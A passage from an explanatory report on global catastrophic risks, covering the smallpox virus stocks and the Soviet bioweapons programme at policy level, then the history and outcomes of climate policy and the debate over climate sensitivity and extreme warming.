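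Mortimer (2018), reviewing a history of the outbreak by the microbiologist Mark Pallen, describes a small, underfunded research group working in inadequate rooms. The group wanted to be able to identify any new poxvirus that might appear after smallpox had gone. Mortimer thinks this purpose was doubtful and that the work should already have stopped. Official investigators concluded that the virus had probably travelled through the building on air currents, but Pallen offers a different explanation. The virus escaped in a rich country with good hospitals, when the whole world was watching for smallpox. The outbreak ended after two cases, which suggests that containment could still work if doctors recognised the disease.

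### The two remaining stocks

Seventy-five laboratories held stocks of the virus in 1975. By 1984 only two still held declared stocks, one in Moscow and the other at the CDC in Atlanta, according to *Smallpox, Monkeypox and Other Human Orthopoxvirus Infections*. The Russian stock is now at Vector, a research centre in Siberia.

The WHO planned to destroy both stocks in 1993 (The Scientist's *WHO punts on smallpox*). In 1996 its member states set a new date of June 1999 (*Modulating Vaccinia Virus Immunomodulators to Improve Immunological Memory*), but that date passed too, and in 2011 they put off the decision again (*Smallpox Still Haunts Scientists*). At one stormy meeting, reported by the newspaper Dawn, Russia and the United States argued for keeping the virus, while other countries wanted to destroy it. In 2024, members of the WHO's executive board called for regular inspections of the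 two laboratories (PHM's *Smallpox eradication*). Both stocks were still in their freezers in August 2026 (Asher, 2026, *6 forgotten smallpox samples have been found in a US lab*).

Supporters of keeping the virus say that scientists need it to test drugs, vaccines and diagnostic methods. The WHO's advisory committee has continued to approve some of this work. *Research with variola virus after smallpox eradication* (Moss and Smith, 2021) describes one such project, in which CDC researchers infected mice with the live virus. Supporters also point out that other samples may exist. In 2014 workers found six forgotten vials from the 1950s in a laboratory in Maryland.

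Opponents reply that scientists already have the virus's complete genetic sequence, and that manufacturers make the vaccine from a different virus. A review for the WHO in 2010 found that the stocks served no essential public health purpose. *Remaining Questions about Clinical Variola Major* adds that other governments could use the American and Russian stocks to justify their own weapons programmes. It also argues that if the two countries destroyed their stocks, everybody would know that any new case was deliberate. The Maryland vials undermine this last argument, because a forgotten sample could also start an outbreak by accident.

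Destroying the stocks would prevent another escape like Birmingham's from the two laboratories known to hold the virus, but it would not remove undeclared or forgotten samples. Even if every sample were gone, progress in synthetic biology means that someone might one day recreate the virus. The case for destruction is still reasonable, but destruction would provide less safety now than it would have in 1980.

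### The secret Soviet programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, which governments agreed in 1972, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It came into force in March 1975, according to *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol*. The convention did not provide for inspections, so its members had no reliable way to verify that the others were complying.

The Soviet Union was one of the convention's three depositaries, along with the United States and Britain. In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the country had violated the convention by running an offensive programme ever since it began (*A Historical Review of Military Medical Strategies for Fighting Infectious Diseases*). Henderson, who met four of the programme's leading scientists in the mid-1990s, said it had about 500 laboratories and 60,000 people, and that its three preferred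 weapons were smallpox, anthrax and plague. One plant could produce tons of smallpox virus a year.

Western governments became sure of the programme's scale only after one of its senior managers, Kanadjan Alibekov, defected in 1992. *Nuclear blindness* lists questions that were still open nearly ten years later, including what Russia had done with its stored cultures and what was happening at military sites that Western experts had been unable to visit. Henderson also worried about scientists who had left the laboratories when the money ran out and taken their knowledge with them.

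The Soviet Union had itself proposed eradicating smallpox. Independent commissions had checked each country's claim to be free of the disease, but nobody had a comparable right to enter a Soviet weapons laboratory. Governments that had cooperated well against a disease none of them wanted could rely only on one another's assurances about weapons.

### A world without immunity

Eradication made a release of the virus more dangerous because countries stopped vaccinating. The United States ended routine vaccination in 1972, and other countries had stopped by the mid-1980s. Most people alive today were born later and have never had the vaccine, and older people's protection has faded. A new epidemic could therefore strike adults and children together, as smallpox did in Iceland, rather than mainly children, as in Sweden.

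People now have defences that the Icelanders lacked. Henderson recalled that when American officials feared a biological attack in 2001, they had almost no vaccine, but within 18 months manufacturers were supplying 200 million doses. By 2009 the United States had about 300 million in storage, and some other countries had smaller reserves. Antiviral drugs might also help patients, and surveillance and containment could work again.

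Poorer countries might have to wait for smallpox vaccine. Lower-income countries had little access to vaccines during the 2022 outbreak of mpox, a milder disease caused by a related virus, and international agencies did not launch a global stockpile until August 2026. Between January 2022 and July 2026, 145 countries and territories reported 190,683 confirmed mpox cases and 529 deaths, according to WHO's *Global initiative launched to improve access to mpox vaccines* (2026). A similar delay with smallpox would lead to far more deaths.

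*For the Good of the Globe* defines global catastrophic biological risks as sudden, widespread disasters "beyond the collective capability" of governments and companies to control. A small accidental release of smallpox would probably not qualify if doctors recognised it quickly and vaccine reached the right places. A large deliberate release might, especially if it overwhelmed countries with weak health services.

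Eradication ended the natural transmission of smallpox, and keeping it that way does not require continued worldwide vaccination. The virus could still be released accidentally or deliberately, and that risk depends on laboratory safety and on the intentions of governments and other groups. No one can reliably estimate the risk, but smallpox has not killed anyone since 1978.

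## What has climate policy achieved, and where has it fallen short?

Scientists predicted global warming, like ozone loss, long before anyone could measure it. Sunlight heats the ground, the ground gives off infrared radiation, and gases such as carbon dioxide (CO₂) and water vapour absorb part of that radiation and send some of it back down. In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated by hand that doubling the CO₂ in the air would warm the world by 5 to 6 °C. This did not alarm him, because he thought the change would take thousands of years at the rate people were then burning coal, and he saw some appeal in a milder climate for Sweden.

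Later researchers asked the same question with better methods:

| Year | Who | Warming if CO₂ doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 1896 | Arrhenius | 5–6 °C |
| 1938 | Guy Callendar, a British steam engineer | 2 °C |
| 1967 | Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald, using a computer model | about 2.3 °C |
| 1979 | A US National Academy of Sciences panel led by Jule Charney | 1.5–4.5 °C |
| 2021 | The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | 2.5–4 °C |

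Most meteorologists ignored Guy Callendar's 1938 argument that CO₂ from burning fossil fuels was warming the planet, partly because they assumed that the oceans would absorb the extra gas. In 1958 the American chemist Charles Keeling began measuring CO₂ on Mauna Loa in Hawaii, and within a few years he had shown that it was building up in the air. Since 1979 the range of estimates for how much doubling CO₂ would warm the planet has narrowed, but its middle has stayed at about 3 °C. Governments acted on ozone even though forecasts of its loss had fallen sharply in the preceding years, so changing science is a poor explanation for slow action on climate.

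Climate change became a prominent political issue in 1988. On 23 June, during a severe drought, the NASA scientist James Hansen told a US Senate committee he was 99 per cent certain that the recent warming was not just natural variation. A few days later, a conference in Toronto called for a 20 per cent cut in CO₂ emissions by 2005. In November, the WMO and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) set up the IPCC. According to a 1998 history by Shardul Agrawala, American officials had pressed for a body that answered to governments because they distrusted the independent scientists who had led earlier assessments.

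### How the IPCC reaches agreement

The IPCC assesses published research and does none of its own. Every six or seven years its 195 member governments commission a new assessment in three volumes, which cover the physical science, the effects of warming and ways to limit it. Governments and scientific organisations nominate the authors, who work unpaid. Outside experts comment on the first draft, and experts and governments comment on the second. The 2021 volume on physical science had 234 authors, who cited more than 14,000 studies and answered about 78,000 comments.

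Government delegates then go through a short summary line by line and must agree on every sentence. They can ask for different wording or drop a passage, but the scientists can refuse any wording that the underlying chapters do not support. In Madrid in 1995, Saudi and Kuwaiti delegates resisted a sentence about an "appreciable" human influence on the climate. After long argument, the meeting settled on "discernible". By 2021, the agreed word was "unequivocal".

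This procedure makes the summaries cautious, and governments sometimes use it to remove things they dislike. In 2014 they cut one summary's charts of emissions by country income group, although the charts stayed in the full report. But in later treaty talks, governments can't easily dispute findings that their own delegates approved. The ozone treaty's scientific panel works in much the same way, but governments could also turn to the treaty's technology panel for practical advice. The IPCC reviews ways to cut emissions, but its rules bar it from recommending policies.

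### From Rio to Copenhagen

Governments adopted the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change in 1992. Its aim is to stabilise greenhouse gases at a level that prevents "dangerous" human interference with the climate, but it does not define that level. Industrialised countries agreed to try to return their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000, with no penalty if they failed. The convention also set up an annual conference, the COP. Its members have never agreed on a voting rule, so they take nearly all important decisions by consensus. By contrast, the Montreal Protocol's members can decide by a two-thirds vote if they can't reach consensus.

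The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 was much closer to the ozone model. It gave industrialised countries binding emissions limits that averaged about 5 per cent below 1990 levels for the years 2008 to 2012. Countries could trade their allowances or pay for cuts in poorer countries, which had no limits. Five months before the Kyoto meeting, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that exempted developing countries. President Bill Clinton's government signed the protocol but never asked the Senate to ratify it, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. Canada later withdrew.

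On paper the countries that stayed did what they had promised. Igor Shishlov and colleagues found in 2016 that all 36 countries which took part fully had complied, nine of them only by buying allowances or credits from elsewhere. But much of the reduction came from the collapse of heavy industry in the former Soviet bloc, most of it before the protocol existed. Meanwhile China, which had no limit, became the world's largest emitter. World emissions grew by 1.7 per cent a year between 1990 and 2015, which adds up to an increase of about half:

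1.017<sup>25</sup> ≈ 1.52

A second round of Kyoto limits ran from 2013 to 2020 and covered less than 15 per cent of world emissions. Governments ratified it so slowly that it came into force on 31 December 2020, the day it ended.

Governments had meant to agree on a broader successor in Copenhagen in 2009. Rich countries wanted China and India to accept limits, but the two refused binding ones while rich countries had done so little. On the last day, the leaders of the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa wrote a three-page accord. Several countries excluded from that meeting, including Bolivia, Venezuela and Sudan, objected, and the conference only "took note" of the text. The accord contained a 2 °C limit, a promise of 100 billion dollars a year for poorer countries and a list in which each country would enter its own target. Governments built the next treaty largely on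 those ideas, even though Copenhagen had looked like a complete failure.

### The Paris system

The Paris Agreement of 2015 sets a global goal of holding warming well below 2 °C above pre-industrial levels and pursuing efforts to limit it to 1.5 °C. Each country decides what to contribute, but every member, rich or poor, must submit a national pledge (a "nationally determined contribution") and replace it every five years with one that goes further. Members must also report their emissions in a common format. They review their collective progress halfway through each cycle, and at the first review, in Dubai in 2023, they called for "transitioning away from fossil fuels". Countries are legally bound to submit a pledge but not to achieve it.

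This design brought in nearly every country, which Kyoto had failed to do. Its weakness is that a country can meet its pledge by setting an easy target. Rogelj (2026), a climate scientist at Imperial College London who contributes to UNEP's annual review of the pledges, points out that countries on track to meet their targets have typically set ones much weaker than what current trends would achieve. Many others need stronger policies to reach theirs. By the autumn of 2026, about two-thirds of countries had submitted the pledges that were due in February 2025.

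### Emissions and warming in 2026

UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report* compares the emissions cuts that countries have promised with those the Paris goals require. Its 2026 summary, reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), covers all greenhouse gases, converted into the amount of CO₂ that would cause the same warming. The annual carbon budget, announced in the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026*, covers only CO₂, so its totals are smaller.

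| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| All greenhouse gases, 2025 | 58.4 billion tonnes |
| CO₂ from fossil fuels and cement, 2026 (projected) | 38.2 billion tonnes |
| All CO₂, including deforestation, 2026 (projected) | 43.3 billion tonnes, a record |
| CO₂ in the air, 2026 | 427.7 parts per million, 54 per cent above the pre-industrial level |
| Warming this century under current policies | 2.8 °C |
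| Warming if countries keep their pledges | 2.6 °C |
| Warming if they also reach their long-term "net-zero" targets | 2.1 °C |

The 2.6 °C figure comes from Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026), and the 2.1 °C figure from Rogelj. By UNEP's calculations, warming has about a two in three chance of staying below each projected level, so these are not worst cases.

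Emissions have nearly stopped growing, but they have not clearly begun to fall. Greenhouse gas emissions were 0.1 billion tonnes lower in 2025 than in 2024, far less than the margin of error of 5.5 billion. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 increased theirs by 7.2 billion. Fossil CO₂ emissions will probably fall by 0.4 per cent in 2026, but Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) gives a range from a fall of 1.5 per cent to a rise of 0.6 per cent. It attributes much of the dip to the conflict in Iran and the closure of the strait of Hormuz, which made oil scarce and expensive. Emissions from fires and forest damage in south-east Asia more than cancelled out the dip.

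Human-caused warming averaged 1.24 °C over a ten-year period, according to *Key indicators of global climate change 2025* (2026), and is increasing by about 0.27 °C a decade. The study's estimate for 2025 alone was about 1.37 °C, Particle News reports. At the current rate, warming would pass 1.5 °C in about five years. Chris Smith, a climate scientist at the study's launch, expected it in about four, according to Health Policy Watch. Single years have already exceeded 1.5 °C, but the Paris goal refers to averages over decades.

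UNEP concluded in 2026 that the world will overshoot 1.5 °C. In the best scenario it still considers feasible, warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8 °C around mid-century and returns to 1.5 °C by 2100. That would require cutting emissions by 45 per cent between 2025 and 2035 and removing about 320 billion tonnes of CO₂ from the air during the century. Nobody knows whether removal on that scale is possible. Newer removal methods, which exclude planting trees, currently remove less CO₂ in a year than fossil fuels emit in 30 minutes, according to the Global Carbon Project. Countries' pledges for 2035 would cut emissions by 11 to 15 per cent, leaving annual emissions 16 billion tonnes above the level in UNEP's best scenario and 6 billion tonnes above the level in a scenario that keeps warming below 2 °C.

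The gap to 1.5 °C would have been 25 billion tonnes if UNEP had kept its previous scenario, in which cuts began in 2020. Rogelj warns against treating the smaller reported gap as progress. The gap shrank because UNEP had to replace a target that was no longer achievable with an easier one that allows a higher peak temperature.

### How long the carbon budget would last

Much of the CO₂ that people emit stays in the air for centuries, so warming depends roughly on the total they have ever emitted. UNEP estimates that five years of emissions at today's level, or about 200 billion tonnes, add around 0.1 °C. Scientists can therefore estimate a "carbon budget", the amount of CO₂ that people can still emit before warming reaches a chosen limit. The Global Carbon Project puts the remaining budget for 1.5 °C at 150 billion tonnes. Dividing by this year's emissions gives the time left:

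150 billion tonnes ÷ 43.3 billion tonnes a year ≈ 3.5 years

This assumes that emissions stay level until the budget runs out and then drop immediately to zero. If they instead fell to zero in a straight line, average emissions would be half as high, so the budget would last twice as long and the world would have about seven years to stop emitting CO₂. The Global Carbon Project estimated the budget for 2 °C at 1,055 billion tonnes at the start of 2026, enough for 25 years at current emissions or nearly 50 years if emissions declined steadily to zero.

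The remaining carbon budget for 1.5 °C is now so small that revisions to the science can matter as much as a year of emissions. *Key indicators of global climate change 2025* put it at 130 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide at the start of 2026. The same team had given the same figure a year earlier, and people had emitted about 42 billion tonnes since then. Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* (2026) explains that the estimate was unchanged because the team found that human-caused warming had risen less than expected. Staying within 130 billion tonnes gives only an even chance of keeping warming below 1.5 °C. For an 83 per cent chance, the budget was 30 billion tonnes, which people will have used up before the end of 2026.

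### Why the projections have fallen

Around 2010, projected warming was much higher than it is now. UNEP's first gap report, published in 2010, estimated that the Copenhagen pledges were consistent with warming of 2.5 to 5 °C by the end of the century. In 2011 the International Energy Agency expected a long-term rise of 6 °C or more under existing policies, and 3.5 °C if governments carried out the plans they had announced. When governments adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, the world was heading for about 4 °C, according to Dawn. Current policies are now projected to lead to 2.8 °C. These estimates used different methods, but the downward trend is clear.

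Part of the improvement is only apparent, because some of the early scenarios were too high. The most pessimistic one the IPCC used, published in 2011, led to more than 4 °C of warming by 2100. Many researchers described it as "business as usual", even though it assumed that the world would burn about five times as much coal by the end of the century. Coal use has grown far more slowly. The climate researcher Detlef van Vuuren, who helped to design the IPCC's scenarios, says that this one has now been abandoned (Dagblad010's *Wetenschappers zien 'magere jaren' voor klimaatbeleid* (2026)). Changes in method also explain some of the improvement. UNEP's projection for current policies fell from 3.1 to 2.8 °C between 2024 and 2025, and a third of the drop came from a new way of calculating it, according to Inside Climate News' *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action*.

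But lower scenarios can be wrong too. Katz-Rosene (2026), in *Humanity on track to emit more CO2 in 2026 than ever before*, points out that emissions are now above every main scenario in the set climate modellers have just adopted, including the one labelled "High". A few years of emissions above these scenarios are weak evidence about 2100, but they are a reason not to treat the old worries as exaggerated.

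Cheap clean energy is the main reason for the real part of the improvement. Electricity from large solar plants cost about 90 per cent less in 2024 than in 2010, and battery prices fell by a similar proportion. In 2024 the world installed roughly 15 times as much solar capacity as existed at the end of 2010. UNEP notes that solar and wind power have continually grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts. The Global Carbon Project finds that solar, wind and electric vehicles now offset about two-thirds of the emissions that rising energy demand would otherwise cause, and that half of the emissions avoided worldwide are in China.

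Solar power did not become cheap by itself. Germany passed a law in 2000 that guaranteed the owners of solar panels a high price for their electricity for 20 years, and electricity customers paid for it through their bills. This created a large market when panels were still far too expensive to compete. Chinese manufacturers then built enormous factories, with cheap loans and help from local governments. Over several decades the price of panels fell by about 20 per cent each time the total number ever made doubled. Between 2010 and 2024 world solar capacity grew about fifty-fold, or between five and six doublings. If each doubling cuts the price by a fifth, then after 5.6 doublings:

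0.8<sup>5.6</sup> ≈ 0.29

The old pattern would therefore predict a fall of about 70 per cent, and the actual fall was larger. Subsidies mattered because they paid for the early doublings, when hardly anybody would have bought panels without them. Afterwards every country could buy cheap panels, including those that had spent nothing on climate policy.

It is harder to say how much the treaties achieved. UNEP calls the Paris Agreement "pivotal" in lowering the projections (Tandon and Keating, 2025, *UNEP*), but UNEP helped to found the system it was judging. The strongest evidence that the treaties mattered less is the United States, which never joined Kyoto and still cut its emissions by about a sixth after 2005, largely because cheap natural gas replaced coal. China had its own reasons to build solar factories, including exports, air pollution and dependence on imported oil. But Germany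 and the rest of the European Union expanded renewable energy partly to meet their Kyoto targets, so Kyoto probably deserves some credit for cheap solar power, even though it hardly reduced world emissions at the time. Paris also made it normal for governments to set a date for reaching net zero, when they would remove as much greenhouse gas as they emit.

National policies can work, though most do little by themselves. In a 2024 paper in *Science*, Annika Stechemesser, Nicolas Koch and colleagues examined 1,500 climate policies from 41 countries and found only 63 large, sudden drops in emissions that they could link to policy. Most followed a combination of measures, such as a carbon tax with subsidies or new standards. The drops added up to between 0.6 and 1.8 billion tonnes of CO₂, which is small compared with annual emissions. The method could not detect slow effects, such as those of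 research spending, so it probably misses much of what made solar power cheap.

Greenhouse gas emissions grew by 0.8 per cent a year over the past decade, down from 1.7 per cent before. If they had kept growing at the earlier rate, they would have reached roughly 64 billion tonnes in 2025 instead of 58.4 billion. Policy did not cause all of that difference, since slower economic growth and the pandemic also held emissions down.

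### Setbacks and advances, 2025–2026

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Donald Trump ordered the United States to leave the Paris Agreement for the second time. The first withdrawal had lasted from November 2020 to February 2021. The second took effect on 27 January 2026, leaving the country outside the agreement along with Iran, Libya and Yemen. That month the government also announced it would leave the 1992 convention and the IPCC. Congress ended tax credits for wind and solar power early, and in February 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency revoked the finding that is the legal basis for federal limits on greenhouse gases.

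UNEP estimated in 2025 that the American withdrawal and related policies would add about 0.1 °C of warming. According to Inside Climate News, the US government asked UNEP to remove US data from that report, and UNEP refused. The estimated increase is smaller than many people feared, partly because cheap solar power and state laws still reduce American emissions. But UNEP's best-case warming estimate, which assumes every country meets its pledges and net-zero targets, rose from 1.9 °C in 2025 to 2.1 °C in 2026. Rogelj attributes this mainly to the American changes. The withdrawal may do more harm if other governments use it as an excuse to do less.

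No other country has so far followed the United States out of the Paris Agreement. In September 2025 China promised for the first time to reduce its total emissions, with a target of 7 to 10 per cent below their peak by 2035. Many analysts thought this too little, but China has often set targets that it expected to beat. Its fossil emissions are likely to fall by 0.9 per cent in 2026, and India's are likely to grow by 4.4 per cent.

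In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, gave its opinion on countries' climate duties, after a campaign led by the Pacific island state of Vanuatu. The judges agreed unanimously that countries have a legal duty to prevent significant harm to the climate, and that their pledges must reflect the highest ambition possible. A government that fails to act with due care, for example by licensing or subsidising fossil fuels, may be breaking international law and could owe compensation. The judges also found such duties in customary law, which binds countries outside the climate treaties too. The opinion is only advisory, and no court can make a large country pay. Its practical effect will probably come through national courts, where campaigners can cite it against their own governments.

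COP31, the 2026 climate conference, met in Antalya, Turkey, and ended on 22 November, two days late. It was the first since Copenhagen to end without an overall agreement, according to the European Parliament's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026). Russia and a group of oil exporters led by Saudi Arabia rejected any mention of fossil fuels in the main text. More than 130 countries, including the European Union's members and many small island states, refused to adopt a text without one.

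Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the European Union instead. They report that it threatened to walk out unless the text repeated the call to move away from fossil fuels, and that many developing countries were willing to accept the draft despite its weak promises of money. Neither account is neutral, because one comes from the European Parliament's research service and the other from Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries. But both accounts agree that the consensus rule allowed either side to stop the deal. The members also discussed how they take decisions, but did not reach consensus.

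The more hopeful results came from outside the formal talks. About 80 countries signed a pledge that electricity should supply 35 per cent of the world's final energy use by 2035, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026), and growing groups of countries are drawing up their own plans to phase out fossil fuels. These groups can act without the consent of oil exporters, but cannot bind those exporters to their plans. Van Vuuren's colleague Michel den Elzen calls these "lean years" for climate policy, but notes that renewable energy is growing much faster than expected.

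### Success against expectation, failure against the goal

Compared with what people expected in 2010 or 2015, climate policy has partly succeeded. Projected warming has fallen by more than a degree, and emissions are growing at less than half their former rate. Corinne Le Quéré, one of the Global Carbon Project's lead scientists, thinks emissions could start falling "within a few years" if clean technology accelerates further. Glen Peters, another of the project's researchers, is more cautious. He says a one-year drop is not a peak unless structural change drives it, and the changes so far are not enough to guarantee a peak.

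Climate policy has failed to achieve what governments agreed. They promised in 1992 to prevent dangerous interference with the climate and in 2015 to try to limit warming to 1.5 °C, and they will miss the 1.5 °C goal within about fifteen years of setting it. Shah's *Five Facts You Need To Know* (2026) quotes Anne Olhoff, one of the UNEP report's authors, as saying, "We've spent decades postponing cuts to emissions." Some campaigners think even the term "overshoot" lets governments off too lightly. Climate Analytics' *UNEP climate overshoot report 'risks being call to apathy, not to arms'* (2026) complains that an earlier UNEP report on overshoot hardly mentioned phasing out fossil fuels.

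Each judgement depends on a questionable benchmark. The expectations of 2010 were partly too gloomy, which makes progress since then look better. The 1.5 °C goal was extremely demanding from the start. Island states won its inclusion in the treaty because of the harm greater warming would do to them, not because anyone had shown that governments could achieve it. Even UNEP's new, easier path to 1.5 °C would require emissions to fall by 5.7 per cent a year for a decade, compared with a fall of about 5 per cent in fossil CO₂ emissions in 2020, when the pandemic shut down much of the world's economy.

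The limit of 2 °C is a fairer test, because governments can still meet it. To do so, they would have to cut emissions by 24 per cent by 2035, roughly double what they have pledged. Holding emissions at today's level would not be enough, because the world would keep warming by about 0.2 °C per decade. Stopping the growth of emissions was only a first step for ozone too, but governments went on to phase out nearly all the ozone-depleting chemicals within about 25 years. More than 25 years after the first climate treaty, they have only now come close to stopping the growth of CO₂ emissions.

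## Could climate change end civilisation?

Current policies would probably lead to a little under 3 °C of warming this century. That would do great harm, but few researchers expect it to kill everyone. The debate over whether climate change could end civilisation is mostly about how likely much greater warming is, and whether moderate warming could set off a famine or war far worse than the heat itself.

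### How much warming carbon dioxide causes

Climate sensitivity is the warming that eventually follows a doubling of the CO₂ in the air. Each doubling adds roughly the same amount. If S is the sensitivity in degrees, C is the level of CO₂ in parts per million (ppm), and 280 is the pre-industrial level, then:

warming ≈ S × log₂(C / 280)

At 700 ppm, for example, C / 280 is 2.5, and log₂(2.5) is about 1.32. A sensitivity of 3 °C gives 3 × 1.32, or about 4 °C of warming.

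| CO₂ level | Warming if S = 3 °C | Warming if S = 5 °C | When CO₂ would reach this level at its recent pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 560 ppm | 3.0 °C | 5.0 °C | About 2080 |
| 700 ppm | 4.0 °C | 6.6 °C | About 2135 |
| 1,200 ppm | 6.3 °C | 10.5 °C | After 2300 |

The dates assume that CO₂ keeps rising by about 2.5 ppm a year. The full warming would come later, because the oceans take centuries to heat up. The formula leaves out other greenhouse gases, which add warming, and polluting particles, which reduce it.

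The case with 560 ppm of CO₂ and a sensitivity of 3 °C is close to what present policies would produce. CO₂ could reach 700 ppm if emissions hardly fall for another century. Reaching 1,200 ppm by 2100 would take something like the old coal-heavy scenario, which most researchers now think implausible. A sensitivity of 5 °C is unlikely at any CO₂ level, since the IPCC gives at most about a one in twenty chance of exceeding it. If the chance of reaching 700 ppm were one in five, the chance of both reaching it and warming by 6.6 °C or more would be about one in a hundred. Warming of 10.5 °C would require both 1,200 ppm and a sensitivity of 5 °C.

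### The dispute over sensitivity

*Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction* (Kemp 2023) cites an estimate by the economists Gernot Wagner and Martin Weitzman that carbon dioxide at 700 ppm would bring a 10 per cent chance of warming above 6 °C. By the standard logarithmic formula, that much warming requires a climate sensitivity (the long-run warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide) of just over 4.5 °C. A major assessment in 2020 put the chance of a sensitivity above 4.5 °C at 6 to 18 per cent, according to its scientists' explanation on the website Skeptical Science. Kemp and colleagues quote only the 18 per cent figure.

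Newer research suggests that even the lower figure may be too high. In *Paleoclimate pattern effects help constrain climate sensitivity and 21st-century warming*, Cooper, Armour and colleagues (2026) studied the Pliocene, a warm period about three million years ago when the air held nearly as much CO₂ as it does now. Recent reconstructions put the Pliocene about 4 °C above pre-industrial temperatures, compared with 3 °C in earlier ones. Taken at face value, that implies a sensitivity of 4.8 °C. But the Pliocene also had smaller ice sheets and more northern vegetation, which particularly warmed the North Atlantic and the Southern Ocean. In five atmospheric models given these sea temperatures, low clouds over those oceans shrank and let in more sunlight. Much of the extra warmth therefore came from the smaller ice sheets and other changes to the land rather than from CO₂.

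Combining this result with other evidence gives a sensitivity of 2.8 °C, with a 90 per cent range of 2.1 to 4.0 °C. A more cautious version of the calculation raises the top of the range to 4.6 °C. Both versions assume that today's ice sheets survive. If West Antarctica lost its ice, the same cloud feedback could eventually begin in the modern climate.

James Hansen, the scientist who testified to the US Senate in 1988, disagrees. In *Seeing the Forest for the Trees*, Hansen and Kharecha (2025) say with more than 99 per cent confidence that climate sensitivity is substantially above 3 °C, and Hansen's own figure is 4.5 °C. Their argument depends partly on aerosols, the polluting particles that reflect sunlight and brighten clouds. If aerosols have offset more warming than the IPCC estimates, greenhouse gases must warm the planet more than it estimates. The past century's temperatures alone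 cannot settle this, because strong warming with strong aerosol cooling would produce a similar record to weak warming with weak cooling. Hansen's figure also fits some evidence from past climates, but Cooper and colleagues found that ice sheets also amplified the cooling of the last ice age, which weakens that support.

The record heat of 2023 and 2024 made some people wonder whether Hansen was right. Boardman, Clarke and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivity and recent record-breaking warm years*, tested this with 31 climate models. Models that warm faster between 1975 and today also warm more in future, so comparing them with measured warming shows which to trust. With the hot years included, they estimated that if CO₂ rose by 1 per cent a year, the world would have warmed by about 1.8 °C by the time it doubled, with a range of 1.3 to 2.3 °C. This was only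 slightly more than the estimate without those years. It measures short-term warming, so it does not rule out a high sensitivity in the long run.

Satellite evidence also counts against low climate sensitivity. Myhre reports in *Constraints on low climate sensitivity models* that the growing gap between the heat the Earth absorbs and the heat it gives off may be hard to reconcile with low-sensitivity models. Very high sensitivity now looks less likely than it did in 2022, but the dispute still matters a great deal. The chance of exceeding 6 °C at 700 ppm is well under 5 per cent on Cooper and colleagues' main estimate, but about even if Hansen is right.

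### Runaway heat and vanishing clouds

The most extreme scenarios involve feedbacks that the simple formula leaves out. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which is a greenhouse gas. In a runaway greenhouse, this feedback continues until the oceans have boiled away, as may have happened on Venus. In a moist greenhouse, the planet settles at a very high temperature and its water slowly escapes into space.

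The IPCC concluded in 2009 that people had virtually no chance of causing a runaway like that on Venus. Kemp wonders whether newer work on clouds will overturn that conclusion, but the best-known simulation of a moist greenhouse, by Max Popp and colleagues in 2016, modelled a planet covered entirely by ocean. John Halstead, who wrote a long report on climate change as research for the philosopher William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, estimates that a runaway would need at least 3,000 ppm, more than people could reach by burning all recoverable fossil fuel. There was also no runaway during the Eocene, between 55 and 34 million years ago, when the world was at times very roughly 10 °C warmer than now and alligators lived near the North Pole.

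Losing low clouds is a more credible danger. Sheets of stratocumulus cover large areas of subtropical ocean and reflect sunlight. They last because their tops give off heat to space, and the cooled air sinks and draws up moisture from the sea. In a 2019 simulation by Tapio Schneider and colleagues, high CO₂ levels kept the cloud tops from cooling enough to sustain this process. The clouds broke up at about 1,200 ppm, which added about 8 °C of warming. If each doubling of CO₂ otherwise causes 3 °C of warming, the total would be about 14 °C.

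Schneider's team simulated a small patch of atmosphere and extended the result to the world, so the threshold for cloud loss could be well above or below 1,200 ppm. At the recent rate of increase, CO₂ would take three centuries to reach that level. The risk of cloud loss is an argument against burning most of the remaining coal, but it gives little reason to expect disaster this century.

### Heat and hunger

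People cool themselves by sweating, which works badly in humid air. The wet-bulb temperature, the reading of a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth, measures the combined effect of heat and humidity. Above a wet-bulb temperature of 35 °C, even a healthy person sitting in the shade with a strong wind dies after about six hours. Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber calculated in 2010 that warming of 11 to 12 °C would bring such conditions, at least once a year, to places where more than half of all people live today.

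Dangerous heat starts much earlier. A few weather stations around the Persian Gulf and in Pakistan have already briefly recorded wet-bulb temperatures of 35 °C, and laboratory tests published in 2022 found that young, healthy adults began to overheat at about 31 °C in humid air. Kemp and colleagues estimate that by 2070 around 2 billion people could live in places with an average annual temperature above 29 °C. About 30 million do now, mostly in the Sahara and along the Gulf coast. The estimate uses a scenario with high emissions and fast population growth, which Burgess and colleagues call implausible because it assumes that the world in 2100 will rely heavily on coal and have no climate policy.

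Heat could make large regions nearly uninhabitable without threatening humanity's survival. Ord argues in *The Precipice* that even 20 °C of warming would leave many coasts and highlands below the lethal limit for heat. It is much harder to say whether people from the hottest regions could move there peacefully.

Crop failure would spread the harm beyond the hottest countries. Kemp and colleagues cite a study of the four main maize regions. With 2 °C of warming, the chance that they lose more than a tenth of their harvest is 7 per cent in any year, and with 4 °C it is 86 per cent. Even the lower figure means about an even chance of at least one such failure in a decade:

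1 − 0.93<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.52

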